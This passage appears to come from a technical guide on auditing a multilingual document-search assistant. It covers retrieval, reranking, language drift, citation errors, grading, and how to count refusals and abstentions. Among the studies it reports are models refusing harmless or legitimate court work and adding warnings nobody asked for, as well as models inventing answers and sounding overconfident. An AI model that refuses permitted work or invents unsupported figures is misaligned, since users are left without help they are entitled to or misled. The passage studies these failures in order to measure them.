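The auditor then compares the accuracy of single answers and majority answers. Suppose that single answers are right 80% of the time in English and 62% in Swahili, and majority answers 84% and 75%. The gap has halved, from 18 points to 9, so unstable answers account for at least half of it. They may account for more, since ten attempts are often too few to show which answer is most common when two are nearly tied, as in the torque example. The auditor can repeat the questions on which the languages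 still differ another forty times. The auditor must use majority answers in both languages, because they are more accurate in English too, and comparing Swahili majority answers with single English ones would make the gap look smaller than it is.

For questions the model still gets wrong in Swahili, the auditor can add the names of products, companies and places in their original form, again in both languages. If the gap shrinks, the model had trouble recognising the names. This is most likely to help in Arabic, where a user may have spelled a manufacturer's name in Arabic letters, and will do little in Swahili, which uses the same script as English.

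The auditor can then ask the remaining Swahili questions again and request answers in English. A correct answer would suggest that the model understood the question and knew the fact but could not express it in Swahili. If the majority answer is also wrong when the question is asked in English, the model probably lacks the fact. If the majority answer is right for the English question but consistently wrong for the Swahili one, whatever the auditor changes, these tests cannot show whether the model failed to retrieve the fact from the Swahili question or lost the answer at a later step.

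## Testing document search and the use of passages in another language

When document search is on, a wrong answer has more possible causes. The search may miss the right passage, the reranker may drop it, or the model may receive it and still write something false. These failures need different fixes, and an auditor who sees only the final answer can't tell which one occurred.

### Measuring each stage

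Amiraz and colleagues designed a test that separates the stages. They used official documents that the United Arab Emirates publishes in both Arabic and English, with 390 laws for one version of the test and the foreign ministry's travel pages for another. They kept each document in only one language, picked at random. A program then wrote about 1,600 questions on the laws and 2,000 on the travel pages, each in Arabic or English at random.

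The two random choices produce four combinations of question language and document language. Because the laws that stay in Arabic are chosen at random, they should have about the same mix of easy and difficult subjects as the English ones, so differences between the combinations probably come from the languages. No law appears in both languages, so the assistant can't answer an Arabic question about an English law from an Arabic copy.

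To test the search, Amiraz and colleagues measured the *hit rate* (Hit@k), the share of questions for which a passage containing the answer is among the first k results. They set k to 20, the number of passages that go to the reranker. They measured the reranker only on questions where the search had succeeded, and the writing only where the right passage had also survived reranking. For the laws, with an embedding model called BGE-M3, the three rates were 82%, 89% and 79%. Their product predicts the accuracy of the whole system:

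0.82 × 0.89 × 0.79 = 0.58

The measured accuracy was 60%. The prediction is slightly low because it counts every answer as wrong when the right passage is missing, but about 10% of answers were correct even after a failed search. On the travel pages, the predicted accuracy was 76% and the measured accuracy was 80%. The model probably knew more about travel from memory, since without any documents it answered 37% of the travel questions correctly and 27% of the legal ones. A measured accuracy well above the prediction suggests that the model is answering partly from memory.

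The same multiplication shows which fix would help most. Suppose the pump maker's three rates are 90%, 95% and 96% in English, and 70%, 95% and 90% in Swahili. The assistant would then answer about 82% of questions correctly in English and 60% in Swahili. If the company raised the Swahili hit rate to the English level, Swahili accuracy would reach 77%, closing 17 points of the 22-point gap.

The rates for the later stages can mislead, because each covers only the questions that passed the stage before. If the Swahili search succeeds only on easy questions, the model has easier questions to answer in Swahili than in English, and its Swahili writing looks better than it is. To compare languages fairly, the auditor should also bypass the search and give the model the correct page for every question in every language, along with the same four distracting passages.

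### Competition between languages

The next table gives the results for the laws with BGE-M3 and with a second embedding model, Multilingual-E5-Large (E5 for short).

| Question | Document | BGE-M3: hit rate | BGE-M3: final accuracy | E5: hit rate | E5: final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Arabic | 92% | 67% | 88% | 67% |
| Arabic | English | 89% | 68% | 51% | 38% |
| English | Arabic | 56% | 30% | 41% | 22% |
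| English | English | 86% | 68% | 88% | 70% |

When the answer was in a law written in English, the system using the embedding model BGE-M3 answered Arabic speakers as well as English speakers. With E5, answers to Arabic speakers scored 32 points lower than answers to English speakers. Both systems used the same reranker and answering model, so the embedding model alone accounts for the difference.

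Both systems did worst on English questions about Arabic laws. An auditor who tested BGE-M3 only with Arabic questions would have missed its main weakness. The Peruvian distributor's notice, which exists only in Spanish, is a similar case for the pump maker.

Amiraz and colleagues tested whether the embedding models could match a question to a passage in another language. They repeated the search but limited it to documents in the same language as the correct one. For an Arabic question about an English law, for example, the models searched only English laws. The hit rates became nearly identical in all four combinations, so the models could match across languages but had failed at ranking Arabic and English passages against each other. Limiting the search also halves the number of competing passages, which makes any search easier, but this is unlikely to be enough to raise E5's 41% to the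 level of the other combinations.

A simplified example shows how a model can match well across languages and still rank badly. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for a text's subject and one for its language. A Spanish question about the LOW FLOW warning is at (5, 3). The English page that explains the warning is at (5, 0), which is 3 away from the question. A Spanish page about something else on the display is at (3, 3), only 2 away, so it ranks first. In a search of English pages alone, the right page ranks first, because an English page on the wrong subject, at (3, 0), is 3.6 away.

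Real embeddings seem to contain a language component of this kind. In *SHIFT*, Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026) compared the embeddings of 533,000 English passages with those of their translations and calculated the average difference for each language. They subtracted some or all of this difference from the embeddings of non-English documents before searching with English questions. In the example, the equivalent correction would move the English page from (5, 0) to (5, 3), where the Spanish question is. Averaged over four collections, E5's ranking score rose from 0.63 to 0.74 out of 1. BGE-M3 had also missed many Arabic laws, but its score barely changed, from 0.715 to 0.717, so a constant shift between languages can't be the whole explanation.

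An operator can look for the problem as *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) does, by taking the first 20 results for each question, removing the correct passages and counting the languages of the rest. At the pump maker, about 12% of the pages are in Spanish. If Spanish pages made up 60% of the wrong results for Spanish questions, but only 15% for the same questions in English, the language of the question would be distorting the ranking.

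### When only part of the manual has a translation

None of these studies tested a partly translated manual, but their results suggest that by translating 400 pages into Spanish, the company may have made its assistant less accurate in Spanish on everything it left untranslated. For example, a Spanish-speaking technician might ask what to check when the display shows LOW FLOW. The page with the answer exists only in English, but the company has translated an overview of the display that mentions flow warnings in a single line. With an embedding model like E5, the Spanish overview could outrank the English page. The word search might make this more likely, since a Spanish question shares more words with a Spanish page. Arabic speakers would not have this particular problem, because there are no Arabic pages to outrank the English ones.

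A team can ask questions in Spanish whose answers exist only in English, and run the search once with the translated Spanish pages and once without them. If the hit rate is higher without them, the translations are displacing the English pages that contain the answers.

The result will depend on the embedding model. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion*, argue that search models' apparent preference for English arises mostly because the answers tend to be in English. In the question set they used, about 73% of the correct passages were in English Wikipedia. After adjusting for this and for differences in subject and collection size, they conclude that search models favour documents in the language of the question, but their figures are more mixed. The question's own language had the highest adjusted score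 for four of the eight languages, while English documents still scored highest for Spanish, French and Italian questions. These scores are averages over three embedding models, including BGE-M3, so a Spanish page may be less of an obstacle with such models than with E5.

As a simple remedy, Amiraz and colleagues retrieved ten passages in Arabic and ten in English for every question. The overall hit rate rose by 3 to 5 points with BGE-M3 and by about 20 with E5, without a significant loss when the question and document were in the same language.

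However, their collections were half Arabic and half English, and they leave open how to divide the places when one language dominates or there are more than two. At the pump maker, equal shares would reserve ten places for Spanish pages even when the question is in Arabic, and any English page ranked eleventh or lower would be left out. With documents in ten languages, each language would get two places. Larger mixtures also cause problems later in the process. *CroSearch-R1* (2026) reports that other RAG methods became significantly less accurate as the number of languages in the collection grew.

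Another option is to search the languages in turn. *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to search documents in the question's language first, then those in all other languages if it needs more, and after that only English ones. If a manual is only partly translated, such a model might find the thin Spanish page and stop there.

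### Newer embedding models

Developers of embedding models usually publish an average score over many tasks and languages, as *Gemini Embedding 2* (2026) and *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) do. This average is a poor guide to how a model performs on a collection that mixes languages. *EmbeddingGemma 2* lists almost the same average for two small models, Jina v5 nano (65.5) and Qwen3 0.6B (64.3). On a collection that mixed 12 languages, their ranking scores were 90 and 79.

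The second pair of scores comes from *MLAIRE* (Jang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which tested 33 search models on collections built to contain the same passages in several languages. The ranking score, out of 100, shows how high the relevant passages rank in any language. The preference rate shows how often the version in the question's language ranks above its translations.

| Model | Ranking score, 12 languages | Preference rate, 12 languages | Ranking score, 122 languages |
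|---|---|---|---|
| pplx-embed-v1-4b | 95 | 52% | 58 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 92 | 76% | 74 |
| voyage-4-nano | 92 | 58% | 63 |
| jina-embeddings-v5-small | 91 | 65% | 59 |
| BGE-M3 | 88 | 64% | 59 |
| E5 | 70 | 99.9% | 42 |
| harrier-oss-v1-0.6b | 63 | 99.8% | 33 |

Several recent models rank far better than E5, but not all of them improve on BGE-M3. On the 122-language collection, which includes many low-resource languages, the Jina and pplx models scored about the same as BGE-M3, while Qwen3 scored 15 points higher.

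A high preference rate is harmless when every page exists in every language, and may even be welcome, because users can read and check the source. It becomes a problem when the only page with the answer is in another language. Jang and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 and E5 differ because of their training. Qwen3 was trained on questions paired with passages in other languages, while E5 was trained on pairs in a single language. Nobody has tested this explanation by training otherwise identical models on the two kinds of data.

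Jang and colleagues also sort each first result by whether it has the right content and whether it is in the question's language, which helps an audit separate content errors from language errors. With a conventional word search on the 122-language collection, 50% of the first results had the right content in the right language, while 44% were in the right language but had the wrong content. In the second case, a Spanish technician would see a fluent Spanish page that does not answer the question.

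### Reranking

In the Arabic-English test, reranking was the most reliable stage. When the search had found the right passage, the reranker kept it in the top five for 89% of the legal questions and 97% of the travel questions. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2026) are more critical of reranking in *All Languages Matter*. They put about 2,700 general-knowledge questions in 13 languages to a system that searched Wikipedia in all 13. They report in their introduction that more than 70% of the top five passages from BGE, a popular reranker, were in English or the language of the question, but give a figure of around 60% in their detailed analysis. Either figure could be high partly because most of the answers were in English Wikipedia, as Park and colleagues found for a question set built in the same way.

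To estimate how much better the selection could be, Wang and colleagues sorted the 50 retrieved passages by language. They had a model write one answer for each language, using the best five passages in that language, and counted only the best answer. An answer's score was the share of the correct answer's three-character sequences that it contained. The average score was about 15 points out of 100 higher than with the BGE reranker's selection.

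This is an upper limit, because picking the best answer requires knowing the correct one. The best of several attempts will also usually beat a single attempt, even if the passages are no better. In one example, the question was who plays the blue lady in the film *The Fifth Element*. The model wrongly answered Milla Jovovich, while a German passage with the correct name, Maïwenn, was ranked tenth. But the top five passages were in five different languages, so the example illustrates the reranker's failure to identify the answer more than a preference for English.

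Wang and colleagues then trained rerankers to choose passages by their usefulness, whatever their language. They had four models answer each question from one passage at a time, and counted a passage as useful if the average score was above 0.8. This method, called LAURA, brought the BGE reranker's mix of languages much closer to the mix behind the best answers, reducing the distance between them by more than half on one measure. The answers improved by only 1 point with BGE and about 2 points with a second reranker, so language bias seems to explain only a small part of the 15-point difference.

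Hong and colleagues trained their reranker, LAMAR, with almost the opposite aim, to put the passage in the question's language first when several passages have the same meaning. The two aims are compatible if the reranker ranks passages first by whether they contain the answer and uses language only to choose between equivalent versions. A Spanish speaker should get the Spanish page for the HV-40 seal table, which exists in both languages, but needs the English page for the LOW FLOW question. The pump maker should therefore report reranking results separately for questions with a complete Spanish page and those without.

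### Writing from a passage in another language

In *EduX-RAG*, Medina, Jung and colleagues report some of the most favourable results for a complete system. Their teaching chatbot is in use at schools and universities in six countries, including Qatar, Finland and Vietnam. They tested it with 3,145 questions and 13 academic journals, each in a different language. The chatbot gave a substantive reply to 92% of the questions. In a check of 577 replies, it cited the wrong journal only once, when it answered a Chinese question about entrepreneurship from a Somali history journal.

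The test was easier than the pump maker's situation because each journal covered a different topic. A question about entrepreneurship had only one plausible source, so the search never had to choose between passages on the same subject in different languages. The chatbot also translates as needed so that the question and the material are in the same language before it compares them. The figures do not measure accuracy, since a substantive reply can be wrong and the search can find the right journal but the wrong passage.

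Even with the right source, the chatbot answered in the wrong language in 27% of the 577 cases, most often when the languages involved included Tagalog, Finnish, Estonian, Korean or Spanish. Li, Xu and Xie (2025), in *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, isolated one cause of such errors by changing only the language of the passages and keeping the question, instructions and worked examples in one language. In one comparison, 92.0% of the replies to Chinese questions were in Chinese when the passages were too, but only 68.4% were when the passages were in English, even though the prompt specified the reply language. Replies in the wrong language were usually in English, even when the passages were in Arabic or Russian.

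Li and colleagues conclude that the models understood the passages and switched to the wrong language only while writing. This is probably true of many replies but not all. When they ignored the language of the reply and compared only its meaning with the correct answer, 42% to 63% of the replies matched, depending on the model and the languages. They tested two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and current assistants may switch languages much less.

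An auditor can measure drift with the *correct language rate* that Qi and colleagues use, which is the percentage of replies in the user's language. It is usually calculated with a language detector, but detectors are unreliable for short technical replies such as "S-118, 25 N·m", which is a good answer in all four of the pump maker's languages. A person should check replies that are mostly codes and figures.

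The language of the passage can also affect accuracy. Jang and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model the correct passage for every question, either in English or in the question's language. For non-English questions, accuracy was substantially lower with the English passage, even though both versions contained the same information. *Cross Lingual Transfer in Tulu Legal Comprehension* (2026) examined the effect of the question's language, comparing legal questions in Tulu, a language of southern India, with English versions under the same retrieval set-up. All three models did significantly better with the English versions, though the test had only 60 questions per condition.

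An assistant that lists its sources may cite the wrong one. Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, gave six models a set of documents and a series of statements, each supported by one of the documents, and checked whether the models cited the right document for each statement. They then translated only that document, leaving the rest in English. With English questions, the share of correct citations fell by an average of 8 percentage points when the document was in Spanish, 13 in Arabic and 24 in Swahili.

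Ki and colleagues interpret this as a preference for English, but the models may understand Swahili less well. Their test with questions in other languages is stronger evidence of a preference. In 28 of 48 combinations of model and language, citations were most accurate when the right document was in the question's language and the others were in English. An irrelevant document in English could also mislead the models, which chose correctly less often when the relevant document was in another language than when both were in English.

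At the pump maker, this could affect Spanish speakers even when the search and the reranker have worked. Suppose the five passages for the LOW FLOW question include the English page with the answer and the thin Spanish overview. The model might take the answer from the English page but cite the overview, and a technician who follows the link would find nothing to confirm it. The auditor should therefore open the cited page and check that it contains the answer.

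Some text should stay unchanged in translation. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), a paper on answering from English-only documents, notes that correctness often depends on carrying names over from the English passages. But an instruction that works for one collection can cause errors in another. Amiraz and colleagues told their model to write all names in the language and alphabet of the question, which works well for the names of countries and embassies. At the pump maker, the same instruction could lead the model to write LOW FLOW, the label on the display, in Arabic letters.

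Errors in units are more dangerous. Some mechanics measure torque in kilogram-force metres, and a reply that gives 25 of these instead of 25 newton metres specifies almost ten times the correct torque. A score based on matching text can hide a wrong torque. If the right answer is "S-118, 25 N·m" and the reply is "S-118, 35 N·m", the reply contains 8 of the right answer's 11 three-character sequences and scores 73%. The auditor should have a program compare every figure, unit, part number and on-screen label in the reply with the source passage. The program must treat 2.5 and the Spanish 2,5 as the same number, and read ٢٥ in an Arabic reply as 25.

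## Counting refusals, missing answers and missing warnings

An assistant can also fail by declining a question it should answer, or by answering one it should decline. Auditors often combine all refusals into a single rate. A high rate may mean that the assistant is careful, that it misreads harmless questions, or that its filters work badly in the user's language.

### Five outcomes to count separately

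| Outcome | Example at the pump maker | Questions that test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal on safety grounds | The assistant mistakes a question about assembling a pump for a request to build a weapon | Harmless questions that contain alarming words |
| Wrongful rejection as out of scope | The assistant answers a question about a seal by saying that it can only discuss pumps | Ordinary technical questions |
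| Justified abstention | The assistant correctly says that the manuals do not give a torque | Questions that the documents cannot answer |
| Failure to abstain | The assistant invents the torque | The same unanswerable questions |
| Failure to refuse a harmful request | The assistant helps with the request | An established test set that speakers of each language have checked |

The pump maker should ask parallel questions in all four languages, but translation can remove the words that make a question sound alarming. In Spanish, *bomba* means both "pump" and "bomb", so a Latin American technician who asks "¿Cómo armo la bomba?" to find out how to assemble a pump could seem to be asking how to build a bomb. Translating the technician's question into English removes the ambiguity. Similarly, a Spanish translator would turn "How do I kill the motor?" into a plain question about switching it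 off. Speakers of each language should therefore write some harmless questions that sound alarming in that language, with a neutral version of each. The auditor can then compare how often the assistant refuses the two versions.

The auditor can create unanswerable questions by removing the pages that answer them. For example, removing the page with the HV-40 seal table, in both English and Spanish, makes the seal question from the main test unanswerable without changing its wording. The similar page for the HV-45 should stay, because real users will also ask questions for which the manuals contain only a near match. If the assistant still replies "25 N·m", the correct figure, it has probably answered from memory. The auditor should count this as a failure to abstain, because no document supported the answer.

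Graders need a rule for replies that express uncertainty but still give an answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) counts a reply as an abstention if it admits a lack of knowledge, expresses high uncertainty or points out a problem with the question. That may be too lenient for torque figures. "The manual doesn't say, but 25 N·m is typical" could pass as an abstention, yet a technician might well use the figure. The pump maker should count a reply as a failure to abstain if it gives any figure that a technician could apply.

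The auditor also has to count needless abstentions, in which the assistant says the documents don't contain an answer when they do. In a test of 50 questions, the French-English system described in *MTRACE* (2025) declined all 10 unanswerable questions, so it would have scored perfectly if the test had included only those. But it also declined 18 of the 40 answerable questions.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three sources of refusals: a provider's filter that stops the question, the model itself, and a filter that blocks the finished answer. On a set of harmless questions that often trigger refusals, the provider's filter blocked 17.4% of those sent to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. An operator who rewrites the model's instructions might reduce the model's refusals but probably not the filter's.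 The log should therefore record which part of the system declined each question. An auditor should also count blocked questions in the total, which Anthropic did not do in its table of scores by language.

Unclear replies need their own category. Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, found that four small open models refused harmful requests less often in Somali than in English. For three of them, this was mainly because the Somali replies were unclear. Dahir also asked the models 50 harmless questions in Somali. The best model gave a helpful reply to 32% of them, and another refused 34%. Without these harmless questions, a reader could easily blame the lower refusal rates on safety training alone and overlook the models' poor Somali.

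### How equal accuracy can hide missing answers

Suppose the auditor asks the pump maker's assistant 250 questions in each language, 200 that can be answered from the manuals and 50 that can't. These counts are invented.

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| **Answerable questions** | **200** | **200** |
| Refused on safety grounds | 1 | 4 |
| Rejected as out of scope | 2 | 21 |
| "Not in the manuals" | 7 | 15 |
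| Answered wrongly | 19 | 16 |
| Answered correctly | 171 | 144 |
| **Unanswerable questions** | **50** | **50** |
| Justified abstention | 45 | 15 |
| Invented answer | 5 | 35 |

Two common measures show no gap between English and Swahili. When the assistant answers an answerable question, it is correct 90% of the time in both languages (171 of 190 in English and 144 of 160 in Swahili). It also declines 55 of the 250 questions in each language, a refusal rate of 22%.

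But Swahili speakers get a correct answer to 72% of the answerable questions, compared with 85.5% for English speakers. They also get seven times as many invented answers. The assistant gives 195 answers in each language, and 24 of the English answers and 51 of the Swahili answers are wrong.

The separate counts also show where the loss occurs. If the scope filter stopped rejecting technical questions in Swahili, and the assistant answered those 21 questions with its usual 90% accuracy, the number of correct answers would rise from 144 to about 163. That would close most of the gap in correct answers but not reduce the number of invented answers, which would stay at 35.

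### Medical questions in nine languages

*HealMed*, the medical test with expert-reviewed translations, measured both accuracy and refusals. It has 1,000 questions in each of nine languages. Of these, 300 are multiple-choice questions, 300 ask how two medical statements are logically related, and 400 are open questions.

Fourteen models answered the multiple-choice and logic questions. Their average accuracy was 2 to 4 percentage points lower in German, Spanish and Portuguese than in English, and about 6 points lower in Japanese, Chinese and Thai. It was 15.4 points lower in Swahili and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. The researchers had grouped Thai with Swahili and Zulu as lower-resource languages, so an average for that group would hide how much lower accuracy was in Swahili and Zulu than in Thai.

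The five proprietary models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, had the highest accuracy and the smallest gaps between languages. Their accuracy was 1.9 to 5.5 points lower in the three lower-resource languages than in the other six. The open models' gaps varied widely, even between models with similar overall accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B both averaged about 65%, but their gaps were 26.8 and 9.7 points. The three specialised medical models still had gaps of 13.6 to 20.8 points, despite their medical training.

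For the refusal count, the researchers examined four models' replies to the 400 open questions in each language.

| Model | English | Swahili | Zulu | All nine languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.06% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.03% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o, the oldest of the four, refused six questions in Swahili and eight in Zulu, but none in English. If language made no difference, a split as uneven as eight to none would occur less than 1% of the time, and one as uneven as six to none about 3% of the time. GPT-5.4 refused two of its 3,600 questions, one in Portuguese and one in Japanese.

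On these medical questions, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no sign of the gap in GPT-4o's refusals. Even with no refusals among 400 replies, the true rate in Swahili or Zulu could be as high as about 0.7%. The refusal count included no Claude models, and *HealMed* predates GPT-6 and Gemini 4. *HealMed* also did not test an operator's scope filter, which could reject questions the model would have answered.

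Refusals were also a small part of the problem. The researchers counted a refusal only if the model explicitly declined and gave no substantive information, so a vague or badly written reply counted as an answer. They had GPT-5.5 score ten models' answers to the open questions from 1 to 5. In English, 10.3% of answers scored below 3, compared with 47.2% in Swahili and 59.7% in Zulu. Half of the Swahili answers had problems with medical terms. These averages come mostly from open models, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash scored about as well in the lower-resource languages as in the others. The Swahili and Zulu scores are also less certain, because medical experts compared GPT-5.5's grading with their own only in Chinese, Japanese and Thai.

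### Refusals that change with the wording

A model can also refuse more often in English than in another language. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to complete 4,900 neutral sentences about social groups, such as "A [group] is known for...", in English and Swahili. It refused 169 in English and none in Swahili, while Gemini 2.5 Flash refused none in either language. Of the 169 refusals, 104 concerned race or ethnicity. Zhang and colleagues think particular English words triggered the refusals, but they could not inspect the model to confirm this. If they are right, the lack of refusals in Swahili is not evidence that the model judged the sentences better in that language.

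Other studies also find no consistent pattern in which languages get more refusals. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of requests that would shift power from one party to another, found that each model favoured different languages. It also cites a study in which refusals of harmless prompts did not differ clearly between English and African languages. An operator therefore can't predict which users will get more refusals, and has to test its own model in the languages its users write in.

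Two studies of court work show how much the result depends on instructions. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court runs small models on its own computers to draft translations and summaries. Its criminal cases describe violence and abuse, which can trigger a model's safety training even though staff have a legitimate need to process these cases.

*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 100 passages from court rulings, each in French, German, Italian and English. Llama 3.3 70B refused 13.6% of requests to translate into French but only 1.9% of requests to translate into German. Google's Gemma 4 hardly ever refused, but it added warnings about the content to 41.2% of its translations into English and 20% to 23% of those into the other languages. A refusal rate alone would miss these warnings,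 which are a problem because a court needs a translation without the model's comments.

Llama and GPT-OSS, the two models that often refused, refused more often when the instruction was in the language of the passage than when it was in the language of the output. The same request could also get different results on different attempts. Wuhrmann and colleagues attribute about 27% of the variation in outcomes to chance, so an auditor should ask each question several times.

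Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, asked four models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments. They prompted the models with and without an opening statement that the user was legal counsel at a national supreme court. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 almost never refused. The table shows the refusal rates of the other two.

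| Model and prompt | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no role stated | 18.8% | 12.5% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, court role stated | 69.0% | 23.4% | 28.5% |
| Apertus 8B, no role stated | 1.4% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Apertus 8B, court role stated | 3.9% | 19.3% | 2.5% |

Llama refused German speakers most often when the usual opening statement was left out, but when it was included, Llama refused English speakers more than twice as often as German speakers. An auditor who left out the statement would have reported a gap in the wrong direction.

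The two studies differ on whether naming the court helps. Wuhrmann and colleagues found that a one-sentence system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) naming the court halved the refusals of Llama 3.3 70B. Refusals fell further when the system prompt was in the language of the request. The different result for Llama 3.1 8B could come from the model's size, the task, the wording or the position of the statement, which Kucherenko and colleagues put at the start of the user's message. Neither study separates these causes. The effects of the system prompts are less certain than the basic refusal rates, because Wuhrmann and colleagues ran each prompt only once on a sample of 500 requests.

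The pump maker's questions are much less sensitive than criminal judgments, and its model may be much larger. But the company should still run the audit with the exact system prompt its users will get, and repeat the refusal tests whenever it changes that prompt.

### Knowing when not to answer

There is less evidence on whether models decline to answer when they should in different languages, and some of the most direct comes from mathematics. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) tested six open models in English, French and Greek on 313 solvable problems and 1,102 versions made unsolvable by removing or contradicting information.

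Most models rarely abstained until the instructions allowed them to call a problem unsolvable. Gemma 4 and two Qwen3 models then recognised unsolvable problems about equally often in all three languages, but wrongly declined solvable problems more often in French and Greek than in English. Two versions of Llama that developers had adapted to French or Greek abstained more in that language, on both unsolvable and solvable problems. An audit that measured only justified abstention would have found no gap for Gemma 4 and the two Qwen3 models, and an improvement for the adapted Llama models.

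Some systems decide whether to answer by estimating how likely the answer is to be right. This works only if the estimates are *calibrated*, meaning that answers with an estimated 80% chance of being right are right about 80% of the time. According to earlier research cited in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), models are generally less well calibrated outside English, especially in low-resource languages. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that training models to follow instructions made them overconfident in low-resource languages without making them more accurate, even when the training contained no text in those languages.

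This can make the same rule produce more errors in one language than in another. Suppose the pump maker's assistant answers whenever its estimated chance of being right is at least 80%, and answers at exactly that level are right 80% of the time in English but 60% in Swahili. Wrong answers at that level are then twice as common in Swahili. The company should check the estimates against correct answers in each language before it relies on a shared threshold.

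### Warnings, doubt and what users notice

A reply can be correct and still omit a warning or sound more certain than it should. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, studied how Claude's behaviour in real use varies with language. The study sampled 309,815 conversations in which users set a subjective task, divided equally among three Claude models and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. A Claude model then labelled each conversation with the values expressed in it, using a list of 339 that included honesty and encouragement.

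The researchers reduced these labels to four scales and adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. One scale runs from *candor*, being open about uncertainty, to *execution*, giving a more polished and confident answer. Claude leaned most towards candor in Dutch and towards execution in Indonesian. On another scale, it was most cautious about possible harm in English and most inclined to accommodate the user in Arabic. It also challenged assumptions and corrected details most in English and Russian, and was warmest in Hindi and Arabic. In Anthropic's example, two people ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality.

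These are differences in average tendencies. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that the four scales capture only about 15% of the variation left after the adjustments. Anthropic tested the labelling on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out that the labelling model read some languages differently from others. The study covered only subjective tasks, so it can't show whether Claude leaves necessary warnings out of Arabic repair instructions, but it gives the pump maker a reason to check. Anthropic does not know how much of the variation is desirable or how it affects users.

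In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had GPT-4o answer multiple-choice questions and indicate its level of certainty. When it used strong expressions of certainty, such as "I am 100% sure", it was wrong 11% of the time in English, 15% to 16% in French, German and Japanese, and 18% in Mandarin. Part of this difference reflects GPT-4o's lower overall accuracy outside English.

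The researchers then showed bilingual people difficult trivia questions with the beginning of an AI answer, and asked whether they would rely on it or look up the answer themselves. Participants relied on strong expressions 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. Multiplying these figures by GPT-4o's error rates gives a rough estimate of how often a confident answer would be wrong and a user would rely on it, which is 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese.

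Hedging did not remove the difference. GPT-4o used weak expressions such as "I think" far more often in Japanese, but participants were also more willing to rely on such answers in Japanese than in English. Counting hedges is therefore a poor way to compare how well an assistant warns users in different languages. The study used older models and only widely spoken languages, so its figures may not apply to current assistants or to Swahili.

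Users may notice awkward language more readily than a wrong meaning. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025), people were less willing to reuse a translation tool after clumsy wording that had no consequences, or after an error of meaning that had consequences. An error of meaning without consequences did not significantly reduce their willingness. A technician might likewise distrust a correct reply in awkward Swahili but accept a fluent one that gives the wrong torque.

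Omissions are even harder to notice, because most users see the reply in only one language. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026), a study of chatbots that infer a user's country from the language of the question, argues that users usually have to detect such errors themselves. A low number of complaints in Swahili is therefore weak evidence that the Swahili answers are good. The study leaves it to later research to measure how much users rely on the answers and how much harm actually results.

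The pump maker can test for missing warnings directly. If the manual says that a technician must lock off the power and release the pressure before opening the seal, the auditor lists those two warnings, asks the assistant several times in each language how to replace the seal, and counts how often each warning appears before the step it applies to. The auditor should also count warnings that the manual does not support, since they can make the important ones easier to miss. A speaker of each language should check that "release the pressure first" reads as an instruction rather than a polite suggestion.

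## Grading the answers and calculating the gap

Once the pump maker's assistant has answered the test questions, the auditors have to decide which answers are right. If they read English and Spanish but not Arabic or Swahili, they can hire people who do, use a language model as the judge, or translate the answers into English and grade the translations. Every grader makes mistakes, and if mistakes are more frequent in one language than another, the measured gap will partly reflect grading errors.

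### Speakers, translations and model judges

Automatic comparison of figures, units and part numbers works in any language, but the rest of the answer is harder to grade. Someone has to check that the 25 N·m refers to the seal's bolts, that the steps are complete and in order, and that a mechanic would understand the words.

Native speakers who know pumps can judge the answers best, but people differ in strictness. If one person grades the English answers and another the Swahili ones, that difference becomes part of the measured gap, as may have happened in the EBU's news study. Bilingual graders who mark both languages avoid most of this. They should use the same key and list of required steps for both languages, and should not see each other's grades. If a second person also grades a hundred or so answers in each language, the auditor can see how often two competent graders disagree.

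An English-speaking engineer can grade replies in any language by having them translated, but is then grading the translation instead of the original reply. If a Swahili reply calls the seal *muhuri*, the word for an official stamp, a translation program may well turn it back into "seal", and the engineer will pass a reply that could confuse a mechanic. A bad translation can also make a right answer look wrong. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compares a model judge's scores for replies in their original language with its scores for English translations of the same replies. The two sets of scores were close for most languages, but the English translations of Zulu replies received more extreme scores than the originals. The comparison does not show which set was closer to human judgement.

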